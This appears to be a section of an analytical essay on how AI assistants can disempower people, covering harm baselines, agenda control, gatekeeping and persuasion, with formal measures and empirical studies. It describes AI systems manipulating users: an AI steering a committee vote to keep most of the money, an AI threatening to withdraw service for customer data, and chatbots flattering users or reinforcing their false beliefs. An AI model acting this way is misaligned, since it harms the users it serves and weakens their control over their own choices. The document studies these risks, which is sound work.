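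They also have an answer for the two assistants and the meeting room. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. To find the harm that Alice does directly, they hold Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was. Since Eve stole nothing, Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't taken them. They do the same when Alice steals $1 and so prevents Eve from stealing $2, and conclude that Alice harms Bob. But when Alice shoots Bob to stop Eve from torturing him to death, they let Eve's behaviour vary and conclude that Alice does not harm him. The last two stories have identical causal structures, so the choice between the methods must depend on something other than causation.

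The choice of default action raises the same difficulty. A doctor and a passer-by each do nothing for similar patients, and both patients die. The only difference is that the doctor had a duty to give treatment 1, which would have saved the patient with probability 0.6. The natural default for the doctor is therefore to give the treatment, which makes the harm 0.6, while the natural default for the passer-by is to do nothing, which makes the harm 0.

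Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who follows them does no harm by this measure, even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that in this case we should compare the treatment with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default level of utility, below which a person can count as harmed. On their account, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

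Neither group offers a general way to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it shows the source of people's disagreements about harm. This defence is fair, but without a way to choose the default, we can't use the definition to settle whether the trapped bystander has a complaint.

### Threats, offers and what people are owed

The philosopher Robert Nozick showed in 1969 that the comparison used to tell threats from offers can be ambiguous. Dahl's threat to fail a student and an offer of chocolate seem easy to tell apart, because only the threat could leave the student worse off than without the teacher. But in Nozick's example, which Kiener discusses in *Coercion*, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason promises not to beat him the next morning if he performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens,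 but a threat compared with what morality requires.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever of these two baselines the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences decide in every case. But most workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer might be coercing workers by telling them they will lose their jobs if they stop working.

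In his influential book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, and it is coercive if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Suppose an AI has managed a shop's accounts for free for years and now says it will stop unless it gets the shop's customer data. This is a threat compared with the status quo, but an offer compared with never having had the AI. On Wertheimer's view, which it is depends on whether the shopkeeper has a right to the service, perhaps because of a promise or because the AI's owner encouraged the shopkeeper to get rid of the old system.

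Rights can be as hard to establish as baselines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* discuss whether refusing an easy rescue violates a drowning person's rights. If it doesn't, a rescuer could demand a fortune before helping without making a threat. The bystander behind the box is in a similar position. Moving the box might take the assistant one step, and people who think we owe each other easy rescues will say the bystander has lost something they were entitled to.

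### Can a baseline be morally neutral?

David Zimmerman tried to find a neutral baseline that would still let us condemn the right cases. Suppose an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island. If the employer is preventing the person from building a boat, Zimmerman compares the offer with what the person would have if the employer didn't interfere. By this baseline, an AI would cause a loss by freezing the bystander but not by leaving the box alone.

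It works less well for the meeting room, because whether booking a room interferes with other people seems to depend on who has a right to it. The same question arises on the island if the employer never touches the worker's boat but owns all the trees and refuses to sell any timber. Counting every act that reduces someone's options as interference would avoid the question, but then a person who books a room under fair rules would interfere as much as one who picks the lock.

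We can calculate the first three baselines in the table without moral judgement, once we have settled details such as which AI systems to remove, but choosing between them requires moral judgement. Anyone who says that the assistant did nothing wrong by leaving the bystander trapped, because the bystander is no worse off than without the assistant, has assumed that the assistant had no duty to help. Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their work on side effects, where they find that a penalty for changing the world still needs some notion of value, because some changes are good.

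*Are Markets Coercive?* proposes identifying coercion in purely descriptive terms and judging separately how much it matters. On this view, property rights are always coercive because they restrict what people can do, but the coercion is more worrying in a company town than in a competitive market with a decent safety net. A study of AI assistants could likewise report a bystander's loss against several baselines. People who disagree about what the bystander is owed could still agree, for example, that the loss is 0.5 bits compared with a random assistant and 0 compared with no assistant.

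Someone who trains an assistant has to choose a baseline, because the penalty for disempowering bystanders must be a definite number. If the baseline is a world without the AI, the assistant has no reason to move the box. If the baseline is what the bystander is entitled to, and the designers believe in a duty of easy rescue, the assistant should move the box even though this delays the user by a step.

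## Control over which options people have

An assistant can keep a bystander's way out closed without doing anything to the bystander, by leaving a box where it is. In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a similar kind of power. They argued that power has two faces and that Dahl and others had studied only the first, which appears when somebody wins a dispute. The second appears when somebody keeps a dispute from arising, by using a community's values, customs and procedures to confine its decisions to "safe" issues.

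In one of their examples, a professor decides to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but sits through it in silence, perhaps afraid of seeming disloyal or certain that nobody else would agree. No vote takes place, so someone who looked only at voting records could conclude that the faculty was content. Dahl's study of New Haven examined decisions that people there had made, so it was likely to miss issues that people kept to themselves.

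Critics asked how anyone could observe a nondecision. A town does not discuss countless things, mostly because nobody cares about them, and researchers who choose which of these omissions count as evidence of power can find hidden power wherever they expect it. Critics also complained that Bachrach and Baratz did not separate issues that somebody covertly suppresses from issues that never come up because of a general bias in how institutions work.

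One answer is to compare similar places. In 1971, Matthew Crenson published a study of air pollution in two neighbouring industrial cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Both cities had dirty air, so Gary's delay needs another explanation. The comparison doesn't show that U.S. Steel did anything to cause the delay, and Crenson thought the company's reputation for power might have been enough.

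### The power to make the proposal

Economists have studied a narrower kind of agenda control, in which one party decides what the others vote on. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the standard model. Suppose a school board proposes a budget and the town votes yes or no. The deciding voter would like to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The board wants as much money as possible. If the town votes no, the budget will be $4 million.

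That fallback is $6 million below what the voter wants, so the voter prefers any larger budget under $16 million. The board proposes slightly less than $16 million and wins. Nobody has threatened or misled the voter, who prefers the proposal to the fallback, but the town spends nearly 60 per cent more than the voter would have chosen.

The result depends on the budget that takes effect if the vote fails, which *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) calls the reversion point. If that budget is $8 million, the board can get only about $12 million, but if it is zero, the board can get nearly $20 million. The voter chooses between two outcomes, and so has 1 bit of empowerment, whether the board proposes $10 million or $16 million. An AI that drafts a committee's proposals could be in the board's position even if people still did all the voting.

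In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges that the model is very restrictive. Predictions about a vote also depend on the rules, on what voters know and on whether they think ahead. But foresight may not help voters. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model a proposer who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the previous vote. The voters look ahead, and the proposer can't make binding promises about later proposals. The proposer still gets their favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the original fallback, if preferences meet a condition that holds in many settings, including the division of money.

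Whoever chooses the proposals in a majority vote can steer it toward many different outcomes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when policies differ in several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Suppose three committee members have $4 each, and an AI proposes new ways to divide the $12, keeping whatever is left over. The first proposal gives them $5, $5 and $0, the second $6, $0 and $1, and the third $0, $1 and $2. Two of the three gain at each step, so if they vote without looking ahead, every proposal passes. All three end up with less than they started with, and the AI has $9. McKelvey notes that such agendas can reach outcomes that are worse for everyone.

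Feld, Grofman and Miller reply that this kind of control has significant limits. It is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central. McKelvey's theorem shows that some series of votes leads to the outcome a proposer wants, but it might require many strange-looking votes, and voters might well notice.

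### The gatekeeper's discretion

The gatekeeper AI chooses two of four outcomes to offer, and the person picks one. To calculate the person's POWER, their average ability to reach goals, we again let each outcome's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. Ordered from lowest to highest, the four rewards have average values of 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5.

There are six possible pairs. Three contain the person's favourite, two have the second favourite as their best member, and one contains only the two worst outcomes. If the gatekeeper ignores the person's wishes, the person's POWER is therefore

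(3 × 4/5 + 2 × 3/5 + 1 × 2/5) / 6 = 2/3.

This average POWER of 2/3 is the same as the person had alone. But a gatekeeper that knows what the person wants could always include their favourite, for a POWER of 4/5, or always offer the two worst options, for a POWER of 2/5. The difference between these cases, 2/5, measures the gatekeeper's discretion, which the average does not show.

| Outcomes offered | Chosen against the person | Chosen without regard to the person | Chosen for the person | Spread |
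|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 |

An AI gatekeeper can leave a person worse off without any ill will. It may offer only outcomes 3 and 4 because its goal is outcome 3, even if the person prefers the outcomes in numbered order and could have had outcome 1 without the AI. Yet the person's POWER, which is averaged over everything they might have wanted, hasn't changed.

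By choosing the right pair, the AI can make this person end up with any of three outcomes (1, 2 or 3), while the person can bring about only two from any given pair. The AI can't make them end up with outcome 4, because they would always reject it.

As in the school budget example, a good fallback protects people. If the person can decline the offer and still use their own two methods, the gatekeeper's worst offer is outcomes 1 and 2, which adds nothing and leaves the person with 2/3. Its best offer still gives them 4/5, so the spread shrinks from 2/5 to 2/15.

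These figures are based on the assumption that people pick the best option available, which may be too generous. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses an assistant that recommends two products, one of which is the shopper's best option. Comparing the two can still lead the shopper to choose the worse one. The spread is also calculated on the assumption that the gatekeeper knows what the person wants. An assistant with a long record of someone's preferences therefore has more discretion to help or harm them than one they are using for the first time.

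### Options that the model leaves out

The gatekeeper is easy to analyse because we started with a list of four outcomes. In every formal measure so far, whoever builds the model lists the possible states and actions, but agenda-setting can happen before that list is complete.

Suppose a tenant who is behind on the rent could get a hardship grant from the council but has never heard of it. An AI adviser suggests borrowing money or moving out, and doesn't mention the grant. This silence doesn't change the tenant's POWER. If the formal model includes applying for the grant as an action, POWER already counts it, because POWER is calculated as if people find the best policy. If the model omits the action, POWER leaves the grant out whatever the adviser says.

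Institutions that use AI can remove options in a similar way, through how they define decisions. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), AI systems help define what a decision is about, for example by treating need as a predicted cost and merit as a score. If the measure leaves out someone's kind of need, that person may never receive a refusal they could appeal. Likewise, an AI that maximised human power using its own model of the world couldn't notice the loss of an option missing from that model.

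One way to fix this is to model what people know. Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER uses the best policy an agent knows about, so it does not count the grant toward the tenant's power until the tenant hears of it. Similarly, Jordan-Zachery's *Nondecision Making* describes bringing more people into decisions and improving what they know as a remedy for the second face of power. But the person building the model still has to know about the grant.

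Another repair is to account for how likely people are to find each option. Suppose someone has four options, finds each with probability 1/2, and gets nothing if they find none. Their POWER is about 0.61, less than the 0.67 they would have with two options they were sure to find. Adding options can therefore leave people worse off if it makes the old ones harder to find.

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, provide evidence that this matters. They asked residents of New York and New Jersey to choose an event from a catalogue of several thousand, with a chance of winning real tickets. Some used filters and an ordinary search box, some used an AI chatbot, and some used filters and an AI-powered search box. The same query produced the same events in all three conditions, so a count of available options would not differ between them.

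People with the combined interface valued their chosen event about 22 per cent more than people with only the chatbot, who spent 26 per cent longer searching. Without a visible menu, chatbot users asked for what they imagined was in the catalogue, often searching too narrowly or for kinds of event that weren't there. People looking for a specific artist or team did just as well with the chatbot, which suggests that chatbot users had trouble discovering options rather than finding ones they already had in mind. More capable models made no significant difference.

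### Can a measure of freedom detect the gatekeeper?

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem about freedom of choice explains why counting options can't detect a gatekeeper. They begin with three axioms:

1. Any two situations with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none.
2. Having two options offers more freedom than having only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more freedom.

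By the first axiom, having only outcome 1 offers the same freedom as having only outcome 3. By the third axiom, adding outcome 2 to both keeps them equal, so {1, 2} offers the same freedom as {2, 3}. The first axiom also makes having only outcome 2 equal to having only outcome 4, so adding outcome 3 to both makes {2, 3} equal to {3, 4}. Therefore {1, 2} and {3, 4} offer equal freedom. The axioms thus imply that the gatekeeper takes away no freedom by replacing the first pair with the second, even if the person dreads both outcomes in the second.

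Sen replied that we can't judge freedom without considering what people prefer. On this view, the first axiom is wrong, because having to do what one would have chosen anyway is different from having to do something one hates.

Counting options also fails to measure how different they are. A traveller who can take a red car or a blue car has as many options as one who can take a red car or a train, so a gatekeeper could appear generous by offering near-duplicates. Considering preferences helps, since most people care little about a car's colour, but preferences are hard to combine with a separate concern for freedom. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement a ranking by freedom. It finds that the combined ranking is consistent (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C) only if the person already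 prefers every set that offers more freedom, in which case the freedom ranking adds nothing to the person's preferences.

Even a perfect ranking of menus would not measure whether a person has any say in what is on the menu. If a gatekeeper always offers the person's two favourite outcomes, the menu is excellent, but the gatekeeper alone decides what is on it. To detect that, we need to compare the menus the gatekeeper could have offered, as the spread does.

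### What AI assistants leave out

Researchers can see what an AI assistant omits if they have a full list of what it might have mentioned. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, compiled such a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. Four AI assistants answered 96 requests repeatedly over a week, giving 2,208 answers. They never recommended 85.6 per cent of the places. Places with more reviews, their own website or published prices were more likely to appear, but those with higher ratings were not.

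Norly, the company that conducted and funded the study, has a commercial interest in the subject. The high rate of omission is less worrying than the pattern of omissions. Nobody wants 4,776 suggestions, and many of the places may not have suited any of the 96 requests, but a visitor who relies on an assistant may miss a good café just because it has no website.

In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) tested whether omissions make people worse off. Lo created 150 imaginary renters, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, an AI model had to pick five of 120 real New York listings, 40 of which met the renter's requirements. One model did this for all 150 renters and two others for 60 of them.

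The models broke a requirement in only 1.8 per cent of recommendations. But for 39.0 per cent of recommendations, the same list contained a home that was cheaper and closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. The better home typically cost $900 a month less. This test suits agenda-setting well because it doesn't require knowing how much the renter values money compared with time.

The renter might still have preferred the more expensive home for its light or its street, which Lo's comparison doesn't cover. The 39.0 per cent figure also ranged from 17.6 to 51.1 per cent as Lo varied the mix of homes, and the listings came from the expensive end of the market. The length of the list had the clearest effect. When Lo showed only homes that met the requirements, the cheapest appeared in 93.7 per cent of answers with ten homes to choose from, but in 53.5 per cent with eighty. An assistant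 may therefore be least reliable when the list is long, which is when people most need help narrowing it down.

Nobody told Lo's models to hide cheap homes, so this is closer to the general bias that Bachrach and Baratz's critics described than to covert control. Renters would have no reason to complain, because all five suggestions look reasonable.

Political advice involves the same kind of selection. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and asked it to recommend a party to each. They compared its advice with a simple calculation of which party was closest to each voter's views, based on experts' ratings of the parties.

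| Result | Gemini | Closest party by experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the far-right AfD | 29% | 19% |
| Recommended the far-left Die Linke | under 2% | 5% |

For just over half of the voters, Gemini's choice matched their views on the three issues better than the party they had voted for, and for about 12 per cent it was a worse match. The voters who gained most tended to have little formal education or interest in politics. Advice can thus help most of the people who receive it and still leave a party almost out of consideration. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports a similar result from the Dutch data protection authority's test of four chatbots. The chatbots recommended one of just two parties in 56 per cent of cases, and almost never suggested some smaller parties even when the voter's views matched those parties' positions. Every party remains on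 the ballot, so a count of voters' options would not change.

Listing an option first seems to affect people's choices less than leaving other options out might. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an ebook from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When a search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first, 26.8 per cent did, which was not significantly higher. When the chatbot also argued for the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one.

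Users can sometimes regain some control over which options they see. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request for a table removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve language models tested. But the table compares only the products the model includes, and clearer instructions did not fix the omissions in Lo's study. Telling the models exactly how to rank rent against everything else was not materially better than saying that rent mattered most. An ordinary list sorted by price would have shown the cheapest home every time. Keeping such a list available alongside the assistant gives people a fallback, which reduces the assistant's discretion over what they get.

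## Control over what people want and believe

In Salvi and colleagues' ebook experiment, more than twice as many people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot argued for those books as when it only listed them first. Nobody lost an option, and most of the people who picked a sponsored book presumably wanted it by the time they chose. Lukes's *Power* (2021, first published in 1974) treats influence over what people want as a third dimension of power, after winning open disputes and keeping issues off the agenda.

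Bachrach and Baratz had conceded that if everyone seems content, researchers can't tell whether the consensus is genuine. Lukes thought that they and Dahl had wrongly assumed that power requires conflict because they could detect it only where people were in conflict. But A can also exercise power over B by shaping what B wants, and the most effective use of power may be to stop a conflict from arising. Control of information, the mass media and children's upbringing can all have this effect without brainwashing, and the people who benefit may not intend it or even know about it.

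In an open dispute, we know roughly what B would have done without A, because B is trying to do it. When there is no open dispute, a researcher has to show that B would otherwise have wanted something else, and how A prevented this. Apparent contentment can also have other explanations. Lukes (2012) describes the view of James Scott, who concluded from studying slavery, serfdom and prison camps that dominated people often only pretend to consent, and that they express their dissent where the powerful can't see it.

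People may also come to want less without anyone persuading them, by adjusting their desires to what they think is possible. Jon Elster calls the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Suppose the rival AI leaves a person with only outcome 1, and the person gradually stops wanting anything else. Their measured satisfaction would recover fully, but their POWER would still be 1/2 and their empowerment 0 bits, because neither measure depends on what the person currently wants. This is a good reason to average over many possible goals, although averaging causes problems in the persuader's case.

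### Real interests

Under Lukes's original definition, A exercises power over B only if A harms B's interests. This definition can cover a contented B only if B's interests can differ from B's wants. Lukes therefore appeals to B's "real interests", meaning what B would choose under relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power. In Crenson's study, steelworkers in Gary had to trade clean air against their jobs. Lukes suggests that their real interest was to have both, which would have required pollution controls across the United States.

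Sometimes we can observe people's choices after somebody else's power over them has weakened. Lukes cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped seeing traditions of deference as good.

Ted Benton objected in 1981 that an outside observer still has to decide which conditions count as autonomous. It is unclear how the observer would know that enough of A's power had gone, or that a third party's power hadn't replaced it. If the conditions include a completely different upbringing, the person making the hypothetical choice might no longer be B. Colin Hay complained that the idea is condescending because it lets academics look down on ordinary people as dupes.

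Lukes replies that anyone who claims that power has shaped B's wants needs some standard other than those wants. He says that which interests count as real depends on what a researcher is trying to explain, and that the researcher has to justify the choice. He denies that there is one correct list. He answers Hay that people are never wholly deceived. By "false consciousness" he means only the result of a power to mislead, for example by censoring information or by making something people could change seem natural.

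This is a reasonable answer for beliefs, since we can check whether a belief is true without claiming to know what is good for the person who holds it. It works less well for wants. The persuader misleads the person if it falsely says that outcome 2 is poisonous, but if it just makes outcome 1 seem glamorous, it may have said nothing false, and we again have to decide what the person would have wanted under better conditions.

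In a more recent preface to the book, published by the magazine Circus Bazaar, Lukes attributes social and political power only to human agents, individual or collective, not to machines or algorithms. He argues that we hold the powerful responsible for what they do, and that AI models lack the independent judgment needed to tell what is moral from what is merely customary. He declines to predict how AI will change power, except to say that it empowers people who know how to use it over those who don't. If Lukes is right, the persuader has no power over anyone, though a company that runs it might. This affects whom we should blame but makes little difference to measurement, because we can calculate how much a system changes people's wants without deciding whether it has judgment of its own.

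### What the measures show for the persuader

If we calculate the person's power from a fixed distribution of possible goals, the persuader leaves them with a POWER of 4/5 and an empowerment of 2 bits, the same as the toolmaker. Effective empowerment falls to 0 bits, but only because the person's choice is now predictable. None of these numbers depends on where the person's goal came from.

Dahl's M does capture this influence. A person who has all four options and is equally likely to want each one picks outcome 1 with probability 0.25. The AI's persuasion raises this probability to 1, so M is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. But M would also be 0.75 if the AI had truthfully warned the person that the other three outcomes were dangerous.

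We could instead judge the result by what the person originally wanted. If the four outcomes' original rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone who always picks outcome 1 gets 1/2 on average. Without the AI, they would have picked the better of outcomes 1 and 2 and got 2/3 on average. By this standard, the persuader does the same damage as the rival, whether it persuades with tricks or with good reasons.

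### Which self should judge?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem with a version of the Markov decision process that tracks the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world. A cognitive state includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and a person in one cognitive state can evaluate what the AI would do to them in another.

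In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he naturally is values doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. After one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more of them at 100. If the AI does nothing for three steps, the total is 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories three times, the total depends on who is judging:

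- Bob as he is at each step gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.
- Bob as he was at the start gives 3 × −100 = −300.
- Bob as he is at the end gives 3 × 100 = 300.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | How it judges the AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob if there are at least three steps |
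| Final reward | By the person at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | By the person at the start | Can lock in what the person wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts | By the person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they change | Often allows the AI to do almost nothing |
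| Myopic reward | By the person now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | By one "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose the correct version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

Judging an AI by what a person initially wants can encourage it to tamper with people's wants, even though this seems the most natural way to prevent tampering. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial wants would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

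Changing how far ahead the AI looks doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that under real-time reward, an AI that looks far enough ahead will bring about an irreversible change in a person if the change can leave them permanently more satisfied than they could ever be without it. The later satisfaction lasts indefinitely, so it eventually outweighs the person's initial dislike. An AI that looks only one step ahead may be unable to carry out such plans, but it will offer clickbait, which raises satisfaction now and loses the user's trust later.

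Under simplifying assumptions, these objectives resemble ones already in use. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers are closer to final reward, which creates an incentive to flatter or mislead the rater.

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same mathematics to a different story. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want the nudge then, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. Yet the two cases have the same actions, changes and rewards, so any objective that uses only this structure must lead to the same choice in both. Designers could add more information to the model, but Carroll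 and colleagues doubt that they could include everything that matters.

### Removing the incentive to change people

A designer who can't say which changes to people's wants and beliefs are good might try to give the AI no reason to cause any. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward function for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one example. The paper's method rewards an AI for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

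Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so their agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing then adds no reward, and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short way, because it has no incentive to rescue them.

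Suppose the persuader gets a reward of 1 whenever the person picks outcome 1. If it must calculate its expected reward as though the person's wants will stay the same, the result is 0.25 whatever it says, so it gains nothing by persuading. But a tutor trained the same way, with the student's beliefs treated as delicate, would gain nothing by teaching. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question. The designer must also estimate how people's wants would have developed without the AI, which again requires choosing a baseline.

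An AI without an incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' interests drifted less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But interests drifted even when the system recommended articles at random, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method therefore protects people only where unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable against such side effects, since people hear arguments from many directions. That would be less true of someone who got most of their news from one assistant.

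### How much a person can be influenced

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure influence in the other direction, from what an agent observes to what it does. They call this plasticity:

plasticity = max I(O → A),

where O is the sequence of the agent's observations, A is the sequence of its actions, and the maximum is over the environments the agent might face. The arrow stands for directed information. At each step, this is how much the observations so far reduce our uncertainty about the next action, once we know the earlier actions. Adding up the steps gives the total. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it doesn't count the effect of the actions on later observations.

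Their central result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. The mathematics treats agents and environments alike, since each receives signals and sends signals back, so the environment's influence on the agent is both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each sees only the other's moves, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment. When a person talks to an AI, the person's plasticity towards the AI equals the AI's empowerment over the person, so this quantity is a possible measure of the third dimension of power.

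Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't have the most plasticity and the most empowerment at once. If a person and an AI send each other ten yes-or-no messages, the person's plasticity and empowerment can't add up to more than 10 bits. If the AI's messages determine all of the person's, the person has no influence. This limit applies to a single stretch of time, so a student can be very plastic during a lecture and use what they learned to change a great deal afterwards.

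The persuader shows why the choice of environments matters. It always argues for outcome 1, so its messages never vary and carry 0 bits of information, even though they completely control the person's choice. If we include persuaders that choose at random which of the four outcomes to promote, and the person always goes along, plasticity is 2 bits. Plasticity then measures how far someone could steer the person, whether or not anybody has.

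High plasticity isn't a defect in itself, since someone with none would never react to anything, including good evidence. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system without plasticity isn't an agent at all. Their main definition covers only behaviour, so it would miss the change in a person who came to despise their neighbours but treated them as before. They also describe a variant that replaces actions with the agent's internal state, which is closer to what Lukes had in mind but much harder to observe in people.

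### Good reasons and manipulation

Lukes was undecided about whether rational persuasion is a form of power. If A persuades B, A causes B to think something B would not otherwise have thought, which suggests that it is. But B accepts A's reasons freely, so the reasons, not A, seem to have changed B's mind.

One way to make this idea precise is to ask what the AI's advice depends on. Suppose one of the four outcomes is best for the person, and the AI prefers one, possibly the same one, for its own purposes. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be any of the four. The person always follows the AI's advice.

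| Adviser | Information from the advice to the choice | From the facts to the choice | From the AI's own goal to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends what is best for the person | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Recommends what it wants | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A person is equally plastic whether the AI informs or manipulates them, so plasticity alone doesn't distinguish the two. The difference is structural in the sense that it appears when the model includes the facts and the AI's goal, which the models of Bob and Diana leave out. Researchers could test for it by changing the facts while holding the AI's goal fixed, and then the reverse.

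This test has limits. An adviser could say only true things but select the ones that favour its own goal, as a lawyer does for a client. The person's choice would then depend partly on the truth and partly on the adviser's goal. An adviser could also recommend the best outcome while giving terrible reasons. The person in the table follows good advice without understanding it, and would follow bad advice just as readily.

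Education should leave people better able to judge for themselves. We could test this by taking the teacher away and seeing whether the student's conclusions still change when the facts do. Someone who has learned arithmetic can find a mistake in a bill that the teacher never saw. A belief that merely survives without the teacher doesn't pass this test, because Bob may remain a conspiracy theorist long after the AI has gone, whatever evidence he meets. The debate over nudging, which Lukes summarises in his preface, involves a similar contrast. Nudges steer people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Critics say nudges exploit people's biases, and point to research in which teaching simple skills, such as understanding probabilities, worked better.

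These tests are less useful when no fact settles the question. Diana may know everything relevant about exercise and still disagree with her tired self. An AI that changes her values rather than her beliefs has to serve one of these selves against the other.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues faced the problem of real interests in practice, because their definition of disempowerment covers false beliefs and also judgments and actions that don't reflect a person's own values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is scrubland, or leave them with the right facts but pressure them into ranking the economy above nature.

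A transcript seldom shows a person's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it had occurred. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Measure | Share of conversations |
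|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs had been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions had gone against the user's values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | under 1% |

The rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the first row would mean about 76,000 of them.

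The false belief usually began as the user's own suspicion, such as that relatives or the government were watching them, and the AI emphatically agreed with it. The user then built on that agreement and returned for more. On values, users asked the AI to judge people in their lives, and it called partners toxic or narcissistic without asking what the user cared about. Little of this looks like planned persuasion. It fits Lukes's view that people subject to the third dimension of power usually take an active part in it, and that nobody has to intend it. It is less clear whose interests it serves.

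Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is useful evidence because it comes from the users themselves, which partly answers Benton's objection. But it misses the people the AI influenced most. Most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them, and Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, perhaps because someone whose values have shifted has no reason to complain. Others may have regretted what they did and never told the AI. Regret can also wrongly suggest that the AI distorted what someone wanted to say, since a person might regret a sincere message just because it ended a relationship.

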